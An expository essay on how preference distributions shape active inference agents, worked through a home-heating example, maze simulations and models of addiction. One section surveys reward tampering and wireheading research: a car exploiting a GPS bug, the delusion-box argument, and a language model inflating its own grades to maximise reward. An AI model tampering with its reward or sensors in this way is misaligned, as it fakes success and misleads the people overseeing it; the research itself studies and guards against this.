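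A very small probability behaves differently from zero. If P* gives the hot state a probability of one in a billion, a policy that makes the house hot for certain has a risk of 20.7 nats, but one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so adds only about 0.014. The agent would accept that chance for a slightly more comfortable house. No finite reward produces a probability of zero, because an exponential is always positive, so a designer who starts from rewards has to decide how bad overheating is compared with cold, which seems a better question than whether to forbid overheating.

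Never producing one of the preferred states doesn't make a policy's risk infinite, because that state's term in the KL divergence, 0 × ln(0/P*), counts as zero. The reliable boiler, which is never cold, therefore has a risk of only 0.105 nats. If the two distributions were swapped inside the KL divergence, its risk would be infinite.

### When the agent maximises reward

As T approaches zero, the entropy bonus vanishes and only reward is left. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) prove that in this limit every sequence of actions that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward. They assume that P* is derived from the rewards by the formula above, and that the agent knows the transition probabilities and infers hidden states exactly. If several sequences tie on reward, the agent picks the one with the highest entropy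 of future states minus expected noise in the observations.

The theorem describes what the agent's choices tend towards as T shrinks to zero. A designer can't set T to zero at the start, because P* would then give zero probability to every state except the best one, and in a house where heating works only 80% of the time, every policy would have infinite risk.

Entropy in the predicted state measures only how unpredictable the outcome is. Da Costa and colleagues describe the preference for entropy as keeping options open, which doesn't always fit. An agent that can go to any of three rooms has more options than one locked in the hall, but a faulty boiler makes the house less predictable without giving the agent more to choose from.

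The proof about sequences does not show that the agent behaves optimally, because the standard scheme chooses reward-maximising actions only when the agent plans a single step ahead. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) attributes this to G, which scores fixed sequences of actions and does not account for the agent's ability to choose later actions based on what it has observed.

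Suppose the house is cold and the agent can see the house's state. The agent can turn on a small electric heater, which makes the house comfortable with probability 0.6 in each of the next two hours, whatever the agent does next. Or it can turn on the boiler, which makes the house comfortable in the first hour with probability 0.5. If the house is comfortable after that hour, the agent must turn the boiler off or the house will be hot. If the house is still cold, leaving the boiler on will make it comfortable. The reward is 1 for each comfortable hour and 0 otherwise.

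| Plan | Expected comfortable hours |
|---|---|
| Electric heater | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Boiler on, then on | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Boiler on, then off | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Boiler on, then look and decide | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 |

The last row isn't a fixed sequence, so the standard scheme doesn't evaluate it and selects the electric heater. The agent would have looked again after an hour, but it judged the boiler as if it wouldn't. A recursive version, called sophisticated inference, works backwards from the last step and assumes the agent will choose well at every step in between. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this version maximises reward over any finite number of steps, again as T approaches zero. The implementation people use doesn't generally infer states exactly, so how close it comes to maximising reward depends on how good its approximations are.

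These results are reassuring for an engineer who wants an active inference agent to maximise reward in the ordinary way. They also suggest that much of what distinguishes active inference lies in the cases they exclude, where P* is soft or the agent is still learning its model.

### The same behaviour from different beliefs and preferences

If rewards can become probabilities, beliefs and preferences may not be separable. The complete class theorem, a result in statistical decision theory, concerns admissible decision rules. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) state in *What is value* that any admissible rule is optimal for at least one pair of a prior belief and a cost function, though the pair needn't be unique.

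Consider two heating agents, leaving aside the hot state. The first thinks that the house is as likely to be cold as comfortable, and treats an hour of wasted heat as twice as bad as a cold hour. The second thinks the chance of cold is only one in five, but treats a cold hour as twice as bad as an hour of wasted heat. Each turns the heating on when

(odds of cold) × (badness of a cold hour / badness of wasted heat) > 1.

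This product is 0.5 for both agents (1 × ½ for the first and ¼ × 2 for the second), so neither turns the heating on without further evidence. A low reading multiplies both agents' odds by 8, so both turn it on. A middle reading divides their odds by 4, so both leave it off. An observer could not tell the two agents apart by how they respond to the thermometer.

The two agents behave differently once they learn. If the house turns out to be cold on half of all mornings, the second agent raises its odds, its product becomes 2, and it starts heating the house. The first agent already had the right belief, so it doesn't change its behavior. To get it to heat the house, the family would need to change the agent's preferences.

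Some statements of the theorem are too strong. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) says that for any pair of behaviours and preferences, there are priors that make the behaviour optimal, but it omits the condition that the behaviour must be admissible. If opening every window in January makes things worse under every hypothesis the agent can entertain, no prior makes it optimal.

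*The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* applies the theorem to clinical work. It describes "Bayes optimal pathology", in which a person reasons soundly from an unhelpful prior and so behaves in ways that harm them, and it suggests looking for the belief that would make the behaviour sensible. But under the theorem, a different cost function could explain the same behaviour, so finding such a belief doesn't show that the person holds it.

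Friston and colleagues think that active inference partly resolves this duality by replacing costs with priors about which states the agent will visit. They add that priors can express some goals that a value function of states can't. For example, a pen that draws a circle returns to where it started, so a value that depends only on the pen's position can't keep rising all the way round. The point is fair, though a designer could add the stage of the stroke to the state and reward each stage in turn.

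Folding both into one distribution has a cost of its own. Gottwald and Braun give a more general version of the Boltzmann formula, which starts from a reference distribution p₀ that need not be uniform:

P*(s) ∝ p₀(s) exp(r(s)/T).

The reference policy in language-model training plays the role of p₀. Someone who reads 0.01 for hot in the designer's file, and assumes that p₀ is uniform and T is 1, will conclude that a hot house is 4.50 units worse than a comfortable one. If the designer had instead set p₀ to how often the house is in each state, say 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the same P* would mean that a hot house is only 3.11 units worse. A reader can't tell from P* alone which p₀ the designer used. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) makes a related criticism, that active inference merges utilities and priors into a single fixed prior, so nobody can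 optimise them separately.

### Control as inference

Reinforcement learning has its own way of turning goals into probabilities, control as inference, which Sergey Levine set out in a 2018 tutorial. In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) compare it with active inference and find that the two differ mainly in where they encode reward.

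Control as inference is one of the approaches that add a variable for success and infer actions as if the agent had already observed success. The probability of success is exp(r), which is part of the likelihood. With the rewards above, this probability is 1 for a comfortable house, 0.1 for a cold one and 0.011 for a hot one. Turning the heating on therefore succeeds with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, and leaving it off succeeds with probability 0.1. If both actions were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.89 for turning it on, given success.

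This agent prefers the reliable boiler, which has a success probability of 1, against 0.909 for the faulty one. But it has a different weakness, because assuming success amounts to assuming good luck. Suppose one setting leaves the house cold for certain, and another makes it comfortable with probability 0.4 and hot with probability 0.6. The expected rewards are −2.30 and −2.70, so the first setting is better. The success probabilities are 0.1 and 0.407, so the agent favours the second by about four to one. Millidge and colleagues explain that the usual remedy is to stop the agent from revising its predictions about the world to fit the success it assumes, so that it infers only its actions. The agent then maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its actions.

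Agents using control as inference therefore explore by varying their actions at random, while active inference agents seek informative observations. Control as inference also keeps an unbiased model of the world and stores the reward separately, whereas active inference, in the comparison, uses a model biased towards predicting that the agent's preferences will be fulfilled. This bias is less worrying in schemes like that of Torresan and colleagues, where P* is used only to score policies, although their agents show that those scores can still affect what an agent believes it has done.

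Active inference and control as inference aren't sharply separate. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) classes active inference as a form of control as inference, and *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives an equivalent of active inference from optimal control. Millidge and colleagues themselves show that moving the preference from the prior into the likelihood turns active inference into control as inference if the agent can see the state directly. They also mention a smaller difference, that control as inference usually attaches reward to states and actions, while active inference usually attaches it to observations. They say designers can remove this difference by rewriting one in terms of the other.

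## Preferences over the world or over what the agent senses

The heating agent's P* is defined over the states of the house, but the designer could have defined it over the thermometer's readings. Torresan and colleagues define P* over observations when the agent can't see the state directly, and over states when it can. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* defines preferences over sensor readings by default. It adds that defining them over states is sometimes more convenient, particularly when the designer already knows part of the environment and has built it into the transition model.

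The risk term has the same form either way:

risk over states = KL[Q(s|π) ‖ P*(s)]

risk over observations = KL[Q(o|π) ‖ P*(o)]

The agent computes predicted observations from predicted states, using Q(o|π) = Σ P(o|s) Q(s|π). If the sensor identifies every state without error, the two risks are equal. With a less reliable sensor, they can rank policies in opposite orders.

### A thermometer beside the radiator

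Suppose someone moves the thermometer from the hall to a shelf beside the radiator. On its low setting, the radiator warms the shelf but leaves the resident's rooms cold, and the thermometer reads middle nine times in ten and low otherwise. On its high setting, the rooms are comfortable, but the shelf is so warm that the thermometer reads high nine times in ten and middle otherwise. The agent's model includes all of this. The designer has assigned preference probabilities of 0.09, 0.90 and 0.01 either to cold, comfortable and hot rooms or to low, middle and high readings.

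| | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| Resident's rooms | Cold | Comfortable |
| Usual reading | Middle | High |
| Risk with P* over states | 2.408 | 0.105 |
| Risk with P* over readings | 0.011 | 3.830 |

Ambiguity is the same for both settings, so the choice depends on risk. With P* over readings, the agent chooses the low setting and keeps the resident cold. It correctly predicts that her rooms will be cold, but its preferences are only over the readings.

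With P* over states, the agent chooses the high setting, but only because its model includes the thermometer's new position. If nobody has updated the model, the agent still treats the readings as coming from the hall, where a middle reading has probability 0.8 in a comfortable house and 0.2 in a cold or hot one. The agent usually starts the morning with a probability of 0.4 that the house is comfortable. Three middle readings raise that to 0.98, so it leaves the radiator on low. More middle readings from the same shelf make it more confident that the house is comfortable.

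The resident is equally cold in both cases, but an agent that prefers a reading needs a new P*, while one that has misjudged how warm the rooms are needs a better observation model or a second thermometer by her chair. The second agent might find the mistake itself if its model allowed for the thermometer having moved, because the shelf warms up much faster than a room does.

### Readings that no house could produce

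A designer might hope to avoid the choice by translating preferences over states into preferences over readings, or the reverse. Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, show that the reverse translation can fail. If both sets of preferences are to fit the agent's own observation model, the designer can choose any distribution over states, but that choice fixes the distribution over readings:

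P*(o) = Σ P(o|s) P*(s).

Take a house that is either cold or comfortable, with a cheap sensor that is right 60% of the time. If the house is comfortable with probability p, the sensor reports "comfortable" with probability

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p.

A house that is always comfortable produces that report only 60% of the time, and one that is always cold produces it 40% of the time, so only preferences between 40% and 60% correspond to a distribution over states. A designer who wants the report 80% of the time would need p, the probability of a comfortable house, to be 2, which would make the probability of a cold house −1. Champion and colleagues use these same numbers.

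If the thermometer were back in the hall, the P* over readings in the radiator example would fail this test. It gives middle a probability of 0.90, but the thermometer in the hall reads middle at most 80% of the time in any state, so no distribution over states can produce that probability. Translating the designer's preferences over states into preferences over readings gives about 0.16 for low, 0.74 for middle and 0.10 for high.

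An agent can still run with an inconsistent P*. Champion and colleagues stress that the problem lies in the mathematics connecting the two versions, and that working agents use either one. With the cheap sensor and a preference of 0.8, the agent would keep the house comfortable all the time, which is what the resident wants. It would still have a risk of 0.105 nats, which more heating would not reduce. The agent could reduce this risk only by changing how the readings depend on the house, either by fitting a better sensor or by biasing the one it has.

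Preferences over states and preferences over observations can produce different behaviour even when they are consistent with each other. Da Costa and colleagues write the risk over states as the risk over observations plus a term that measures how far the agent's beliefs about the state, after each possible reading, would be from those that P* implies. They treat this term as close to zero when they replace one risk with the other, which they find most useful when the agent doesn't yet have a settled model. With the cheap sensor, though, the term can be almost all of the risk over states. If P* assigns 0.9 to comfortable and 0.1 to cold, the matching preferences over readings are 0.58 and 0.42.

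| | House certain to be comfortable | House certain to be cold |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over states | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Risk over readings | 0.001 | 0.065 |

The sensor gives similar readings in both houses, so an agent that compares readings has little reason to heat. The softmax gives this agent a 0.52 probability of heating, compared with 0.90 for an agent that compares states.

Champion and colleagues conclude that preferences over states are safer when an agent needs both kinds, but they see two practical obstacles. In agents built from neural networks, the network learns its own states, and the designer may be unable to find one that means "comfortable". States also don't exist until someone has built or trained a model, whereas a thermometer gives readings before then.

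### An agent misled about its own needs

An agent that regulates its own body has to infer its internal state too. Zebrafish will return to a place where they received a drug, although the drug meets no nutritional need. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes how an active inference agent could come to do the same. The agent has three needs. Separate simulators hold the true state of its body and surroundings and give it only a limited set of sensor readings.

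In the proposed test, the agent receives signals that used to lead reliably to a preferred state but no longer do, like the taste of food in something that contains no nourishment. Solms and colleagues predict that the agent will go where it receives these signals, infer that it can relieve a need there, and prioritize that need. It would keep returning until the real deficit grew large enough to outweigh the misleading signals.

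This is a prediction from the agent's design, so it shows how false inference could produce the behaviour, not that it has. If the prediction is right, the agent would prefer the place only in the sense of choosing it. Its P* would still favour a well-supplied body, but the agent would be wrong about what the place does for that body.

In a related simulation, *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026), Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues from the same group put an agent on a six-by-six grid with one food tile and one water tile. The agent could die of hunger, thirst or lack of oxygen, and being in the water used up oxygen. Each internal signal gave the right level with probability 0.65. In one condition, this probability rose to 0.9 for the need the agent believed most urgent and fell to 0.525 for each of the other two. Average survival rose from 56% to 83% of a 120-step episode.

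At least some of the benefit seems to come from how the agent used its evidence, rather than from better evidence. The change affected both the signals and the agent's model of them. In a further test on six of the eleven layouts, Grimbly and colleagues changed only the model. Survival still rose by 0.33, even though the signals were as noisy as before.

The simulation also shows a limit of preferences over observations. The preferences that changed with the agent's needs were for the food and water it could find on the tiles, not for the levels in its body. There is no oxygen tile, so these preferences could maintain the agent's oxygen level only indirectly, by leading the agent out of the water.

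### Tampering with sensors and rewards

In these examples the sensor readings are wrong by accident. Safety researchers also worry that an agent might corrupt its own readings on purpose. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the program that computes the reward from tampering with the information that the program receives. An agent tampers with the program if it rewrites it to return the maximum score. The paper's example of tampering with the information is a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

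Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made the worry precise with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out their argument. The box gives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, while honest work gives an average of r, which is less than 1. If the agent thinks the box exists with probability P, using it is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). The agent therefore prefers the box once

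P > 1/(2 − r).

For r = 0.8, that is a probability of 0.83. The agent can become more certain that the box exists by exploring. Ring and Orseau concluded that agents seeking reward, a goal or accurate predictions would use the box, but that agents seeking knowledge would not do so consistently.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a similar result for agents whose reward depends only on observations. "Wireheading" is a common name for this kind of tampering, after rats that neglected food to stimulate electrodes in their brains. If a tampering action always produces a reward of 1 and honest actions produce at most r, tampering is better by at least 1 − r, however heavily the agent discounts the future. The proof makes the strong assumptions that the tampering action is available in every state and never fails.

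They also trained two small language models, using each model's own grades as its reward. On one-sentence news summaries, Llama-3.1-8B soon earned a reward of about 0.95, while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. With outside grading, accuracy was about 0.20. In a third condition, the model graded itself but the grade didn't affect its reward. Its grades still exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade set the reward, so part of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. The experiment confirms the incentive to tamper, but tampering only required writing down a high number, so the result doesn't show much ingenuity.

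Hibbard's remedy is to have the agent learn a model of its environment and calculate utility from the model instead of from its observations. He uses his dogs as an example. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He cares how they are, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would give him a false picture of them. He supports the remedy with two worked examples, not a general proof. Before the agent has learned its model, the designer still has to describe the dogs well enough for the agent to find them in it.

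Defining P* over states is a version of this remedy. We can test how well it works by putting the thermometer back in the hall and giving the agent a heating pad that makes the thermometer read "middle" whatever the temperature. The table shows risk plus ambiguity for one hour, leaving out anything the agent might learn about its model.

| Plan | P* over states | P* over readings |
|---|---|---|
| Heat the rooms, leave the thermometer alone | 0.744 | 0.786 |
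| Leave the rooms cold, use the pad | 2.408 | 0.105 |
| Heat the rooms, use the pad | 0.105 | 0.105 |

If P* is defined over readings, the agent has no reason to heat the rooms once it has the pad. If P* is defined over states, the agent does heat them, but it still prefers to use the pad, because a thermometer that always reads middle has no ambiguity. This causes trouble later, when the boiler fails and the agent can't tell. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that needs its observations to choose good actions has a reason to keep them accurate. But the standard scheme, which scores fixed sequences of actions, leaves that reason out.

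Everitt and colleagues give two further conditions for rewards based on an agent's beliefs. First, the reward function must interpret the beliefs correctly. If retraining swaps the order of the states, the pair (0.9, 0.1) might change from "probably comfortable" to "probably cold", and a P* in the old order would then favour a cold house. Second, the beliefs must track the task, which requires observations that sometimes reveal how the task is going. An agent trained only to predict a thermometer on a radiator shelf may never represent the resident's rooms.

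Animals can judge their condition only from internal signals, yet most don't starve themselves by tampering with those signals. This may be because evolution has given them good priors about their internal states. Animals that could satisfy their preferences without food or warmth left few descendants, so the preferences that survive are hard to satisfy except by eating and keeping warm.

This explains why an animal's preferences are good, but the animal can still be wrong about whether it has met them. Solms and colleagues note that a human brain infers the state of a body of some 30 trillion cells from about 10 million sensory neurons, and that a more detailed picture would take more energy. Drugs exploit the resulting uncertainty. A heating agent doesn't have evolution's protection, and selection by its owners could work against the resident. An agent that warms only the shelf burns less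 fuel than one that heats her rooms, so a family that chose between them by their fuel bills would keep the wrong one.

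## How behaviour changes when the preference distribution changes

After deciding whether P* covers rooms or readings, a designer must still choose the probabilities. P* can put nearly all the probability on one state or spread it over several, and it can stay fixed or change over time. Torresan and colleagues built four kinds of agent that differ only in these two respects and ran them through the same small maze.

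### Four kinds of agent in a maze

The maze is a three-by-three grid with no obstacles. Every agent starts in the top left corner and should reach the bottom right, which takes at least four moves. The agent can see which tile it is on. A move from a given tile always has the same result, which the agent has to learn by trying it. The agent considers every sequence of four moves, which makes 4⁴ = 256 policies. Only the six policies that combine two moves down with two moves to the right reach the goal.

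Two of the four kinds of agent had hard preferences, meaning a P* with nearly all its probability on one tile. The other two had soft preferences, which gave more probability to tiles closer to the goal by Manhattan distance (the number of horizontal and vertical moves between two tiles). One hard kind and one soft kind also had intermediate goals, an approach Torresan and colleagues call goal shaping. These agents had a separate P* for each time step, and together the distributions marked out a route from corner to corner. The other agents used a single P* throughout. Ten agents of each kind trained for 200 episodes of five time steps.

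| Preferences | Intermediate goals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Yes | All ten agents reach the goal in every episode from the eighth on |
| Soft | Yes | Slower to learn, with occasional failures throughout |
| Hard | No | A sharp drop around episode 50, then at least 60% succeed in most episodes |
| Soft | No | A deeper drop around episode 50, then much the same |

Without intermediate goals, agents with hard and soft preferences performed about the same. The soft agents were on the goal tile 15% of the time and the hard ones 14.2%. An agent can't reach the goal before the last of the five steps, so the highest possible figure is 20%, and the soft agents succeeded in about 75% of episodes and the hard ones in about 71%. With ten agents of each kind, that difference is too small to show that soft preferences work better.

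With intermediate goals, hard preferences did better than soft ones. This is because once an agent has learned what its moves do, every policy predicts a single tile with certainty at each step, which can't match a P* that is spread over several tiles. In agents with soft preferences, the risk of every policy settled between 2 and 4 nats, with no clear gap between policies that solved the maze and those that didn't.

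The most reliable agents also learned the least about the maze. They settled on one route and repeated it, whereas the agents without intermediate goals eventually found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked a route, though they didn't test this.

For the heating agent, intermediate goals would be a timetable, such as 16 degrees by six o'clock, 18 by seven and 20 by eight. An agent that always kept to it would learn how the house warms up on an ordinary morning, but little about what to do when the boiler started an hour late. The designer also has to know a good timetable beforehand. In a bigger problem, a good sequence of intermediate goals may be what the designer wanted the agent to find.

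### When ignorance lowers the risk

The drop around episode 50 occurred even though the agents had already reached the goal many times. Torresan and colleagues attribute it to the risk term, which can favour a policy because the agent doesn't know where that policy leads.

Suppose the designer of the heating agent hardens P* to 0.01 for cold, 0.98 for comfortable and 0.01 for hot. The agent has learned that one radiator setting leaves the house cold with probability 0.6 and comfortable with probability 0.4. It has never tried a second setting, and gives each of the three states a probability of one third. The risk of the known setting is

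0.6 ln(0.6/0.01) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.98) ≈ 2.098 nats,

and the risk of the untried one is

⅓ ln(0.333/0.01) + ⅓ ln(0.333/0.98) + ⅓ ln(0.333/0.01) ≈ 1.978 nats.

The agent prefers the untried setting, even though it estimates that this setting is less likely to make the house comfortable. Splitting the risk into two parts shows why.

| | Known setting | Untried setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a comfortable house | 0.40 | 0.33 |
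| Average surprise of the outcome under P* | 2.771 | 3.077 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.673 | 1.099 |
| Risk (surprise minus entropy) | 2.098 | 1.978 |

The faulty boiler had the same advantage, but its outcomes really were unpredictable, whereas here the entropy is only in the agent's beliefs. Even if the untried setting would make the house hot every time, the agent would still score it higher for seeming hard to predict. The information gain in G also favours the untried setting, so the agent in effect rewards exploration twice.

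The effect is much stronger in a maze, where even on a perfect route the agent spends most of its time on tiles other than the goal. If P* gives the goal tile 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01, a four-move route that is certain to succeed has a risk of 13.9 nats, because its first three moves end on tiles with a preference of 0.01. Over the same four moves, a policy the agent knows nothing about, so that it considers every tile equally likely at every step, has a risk of 7.6 nats. Intermediate goals reverse the order. If P* instead gives 0.92 to the right tile for each step, the successful route has a risk of only 0.3 nats, while the unknown policy stays at 7.6.

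The agents in the experiment had some protection against this. The softmax also includes the term for how well each policy explains the observations, which penalises policies with vague predictions. Choosing actions by adding up the probabilities of many policies helped too. The agents still made mistakes when failing policies together gave more probability to a wrong move than to a right one.

The agent eventually corrects this error by trying unfamiliar policies and learning where they lead. If a policy leads somewhere bad, its risk rises. Torresan and colleagues therefore describe the effect as an additional, implicit drive to explore. In some agents, the failing policies started to become less probable at about episode 160. A wasted episode does no harm in a simulated maze, but in the house the resident has to sit through every trial.

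### Testing the remedy

Torresan and colleagues propose soft preferences as a way to limit the effect. In the house, however, softening P* to 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15 makes it worse. The known setting now has a risk of 0.608 nats and the untried one 0.285, which widens the gap from 0.12 to 0.32. Softening reduces the penalty for bad states, but the untried setting keeps all of its extra entropy. A harder P* does work in this case. With 0.001 for cold and hot and 0.998 for comfortable, the known setting has a slightly lower risk than the untried one, at 3.472 nats against 3.507.

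This isn't quite a fair test, because their soft preferences depended on distance from the goal, and in a house with three states, cold and hot are both one step from comfortable. We can therefore add a fourth state, freezing, which is two steps away. The known setting still leaves the house cold with probability 0.6 and comfortable with probability 0.4, and the agent gives each state probability 0.25 under the untried setting. In the last row of the table, each step away from comfortable divides the preference by ten.

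| P* for freezing, cold, comfortable, hot | Risk of known setting | Risk of untried setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hard: 0.010, 0.010, 0.970, 0.010 | 2.102 | 2.075 |
| Soft, the same for all bad states: 0.058, 0.058, 0.826, 0.058 | 1.113 | 0.799 |
| Soft, graded by distance: 0.008, 0.083, 0.826, 0.083 | 0.899 | 1.107 |

The last two rows give comfortable the same probability, so the difference in behaviour comes from the grading. A soft P* doesn't help unless it is also graded. The untried setting might freeze the house, and a graded P* gives that outcome a much lower probability than the house staying cold.

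Grading the preferences doesn't always solve the problem. In the maze, a P* that falls tenfold with each tile gives the successful route a risk of 14.7 nats and the unknown policy 10.5. That gap of 4.2 nats is smaller than the 6.3 under the hard P*, but the unknown policy still has the lower risk. This is consistent with the results of Torresan and colleagues, who claim only that soft preferences limit the problem. Some failing policies still had the lowest risk in both kinds of agent without intermediate goals. Grading also needs a sensible measure of distance. A designer can count tiles, but how much worse freezing is than cold depends on the resident.

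Softening preferences also affects exploration more generally. In *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents*, Neacsu, Mirza and colleagues (2022) simulated agents that moved between rooms of sixteen tiles, with one rewarding tile in each room. Agents with a weaker preference for reward explored more, found the reward less often and learned a different model of the rooms. This is the same trade-off as in the maze, but without intermediate goals.

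Some of this exploration is useful. Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019), in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, describe a rat that can take a small, certain reward in one arm of a maze or gamble on a larger one in the other. If the rat knows that the gamble succeeds half the time, the outcome is uncertain, but the rat learns nothing about the odds by trying again. If it doesn't know the odds, it can learn about them by gambling, and the simulated agent at first favours the gamble for that reason. Unlike the information gain in G, the entropy in the risk term doesn't distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty, so it can make a faulty boiler and an untried radiator setting look equally attractive.

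### Watching a need or wanting its remedy

P* can also change while the agent is running. Grimbly and colleagues used their foraging grid world to compare two ways of dealing with an urgent need. The agent can increase sensory precision for that need, which sharpens its signal at the expense of the others, or it can keep the signals the same and change its preferences.

The agent estimates its food and water levels, each on a scale from 0 (fatal) to 10 (full). It subtracts each estimate from 15 to score food and water, and a softmax turns the scores into the preference distribution P*. When both levels are 10, food and water each score 5, so the agent prefers neither. If its water level falls to 4 while its food level stays at 10, water scores 11, and P* makes finding water e⁶, or about 400, times as probable as finding food. If either level becomes critical, a large penalty rules out nearly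 everything except the remedy.

Grimbly and colleagues tested each change separately and both together, on eleven layouts of food and water with eight runs on each.

| Condition | Average share of the episode survived |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.56 |
| Reweighted preferences | 0.67 |
| Sensory precision | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.94 |

The 95% interval for the gain from preferences alone runs from −0.06 to +0.27, so the change might have reduced survival. When Grimbly and colleagues divided the layouts afterwards, they found that preferences had raised survival by 0.36 on the five where the ordinary agent struggled and lowered it by 0.11 on the other six. This suggested that reweighting commits the agent too strongly to one need, which would help an agent that is failing but hurt one that is coping.

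A later test on 72 new layouts, with the analysis fixed in advance, did not support that idea. On the 24 hardest layouts, the effect of preferences was −0.008, with an interval that included zero. The largest benefit, 0.19, was on the easiest layouts. Preferences may have made little difference on the hard layouts because the agent usually died before it could reach food or water, so a stronger preference for water couldn't help much. In the runs used to rank difficulty, 51 of the 72 layouts tied at a survival of 0.083, or 10 steps out of 120, which is about how long an agent lasts if it never eats or drinks.

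Across all 72 layouts, the preference change and the precision change helped by similar amounts. The preference change added 0.08 on average (interval 0.046 to 0.118), and the interval for the precision change was 0.076 to 0.147. It would be hard to tell which change an agent had from how long it lived alone.

Measurements inside the agents are more informative. On the original layouts, precision made the agent more certain about the state of its body. Reweighting kept the most endangered need further from its fatal level, by 5% of its range on average, while precision had no clear effect on this margin. Both reduced the time the agent spent with two needs close to their fatal levels, from about 2% of steps to under 0.1%, but by different means. On the new layouts, however, precision also affected the margin, and reweighting also affected the agent's certainty.

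Reweighting also changed what the agent learned, even though preferences play no part in the learning rule. The reweighted agent visited fewer levels of need, because an agent that goes for water as soon as it is thirsty rarely experiences severe thirst. Its learned model was worse when averaged over all levels, but slightly better on the levels it had visited. The agent with the better margin therefore also has the poorer model of an emergency, which seems a good trade-off as long as no emergency occurs.

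The benefit of precision depends on directing it to the right need. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) found that, in an earlier version of the world, agents survived 41% of trials when they directed precision to the most urgent need and 20% when they spread it evenly. Directing it to the least urgent need did worse than spreading it evenly. About half of the benefit disappeared when only the planner had to use evenly spread precision, so the benefit didn't come only from better perception.

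Two heating agents could differ in the same way. On cold evenings, one takes more readings in the resident's bedroom, and the other gives a warm bedroom more weight in P*. Their temperature records might be almost identical all winter, so a family that compared only those records couldn't predict how the agents would behave if the bedroom thermometer failed. The first agent would lose its advantage, while the second would keep favouring the bedroom, using whatever information it had left.

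### Sound inference from a poor model

Psychiatrists face this problem with people, whose models they can't inspect directly. *Optimal inference with suboptimal models* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015) considers addiction as a case of sound reasoning from an unhelpful prior.

A game illustrates how behaviour changes with the preference distribution. A player holds a small offer of between 9 and 35 pence and can accept it or wait for an offer of 80 pence. While the player waits, the small offer may disappear, leaving the player with nothing. The longer the player waits, the more likely the small offer is to disappear and the less likely the high offer is to arrive.

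Suppose the small offer is 20 pence and one turn is left. During that turn, the high offer of 80 pence comes with probability 0.15 and the small offer disappears with probability 0.3. Waiting is worth 0.15 × 80 + 0.55 × 20 = 23 pence on average, compared with 20 pence for accepting. A pessimist who puts the chance of disappearance at 0.6 values waiting at only 17 pence. With a softmax precision of 1 per penny, a player with the right odds accepts the small offer 5% of the time and the pessimist accepts it 95% of the time. A player with the right odds but a precision of 0.1 per penny accepts it 43% of the time.

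The second and third players both tend to settle for too little, but for unrelated reasons. Schwartenbeck and colleagues simulated 256 games for each setting and found that low precision led players to accept early, at widely scattered turns, while pessimism about the offer led them to accept early at more consistent times. They suggest that low precision might describe impulsiveness in addiction, and pessimism the anxious caution of obsessive-compulsive disorder. Players who underestimated the chance of losing the offer waited too long, as an overconfident gambler might. Schwartenbeck and colleagues hypothesise that addiction combines this optimism with low precision.

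All of these players prefer 80 pence to 20, so none has an unusual P*. They differ in their prior beliefs about the odds, or in their confidence that a plan will work. In treatment, evidence about the real odds should help the pessimist, but the player with low precision already knows them.

The paper offered simulations and untested predictions. Later data support part of the hypothesis. In *Slower Learning Rates from Negative Outcomes in Substance Use Disorder*, Smith, Taylor and colleagues (2022) followed 83 people who had sought treatment and compared them with 48 healthy controls. At the start, the patients chose less precisely than the controls in a task that required balancing exploration and exploitation. Their learning rates also differed from those of the controls, which the hypothesis had not specifically predicted.

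*Computational Mechanisms of Learning and Forgetting Differentiate Affective and Substance Use Disorders*, which also fits an active inference model to patients' choices, includes a parameter for another kind of pessimism. It makes a person expect bad outcomes from options they haven't chosen, which discourages exploration. This is the reverse of what happened in the maze, and a designer could use it there. If the heating agent expected an untried setting to leave the house cold with probability 0.45, comfortable with 0.10 and hot with 0.45, its risk under the hard P* would be 3.198 nats, well above the 2.098 of the known setting. The agent would stop preferring the untried setting without any change to P*, but it might never discover if that setting was the best one.

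This kind of explanation can be applied to a wide range of behaviour. *A Bayesian Account of Psychopathy* (Prosser, Friston and colleagues, 2018) models lack of remorse and self-aggrandisement as entrenched inferences that protect a person from painful beliefs about themselves. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)*, a review of such work, raises the same problem as the complete class theorem, and adds that some conditions, probably including dementia and drug-induced psychosis, do involve broken inference. A model that fits someone's choices is more convincing if it also predicts something else, such as how they will respond to new information.

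### From nine tiles to larger systems

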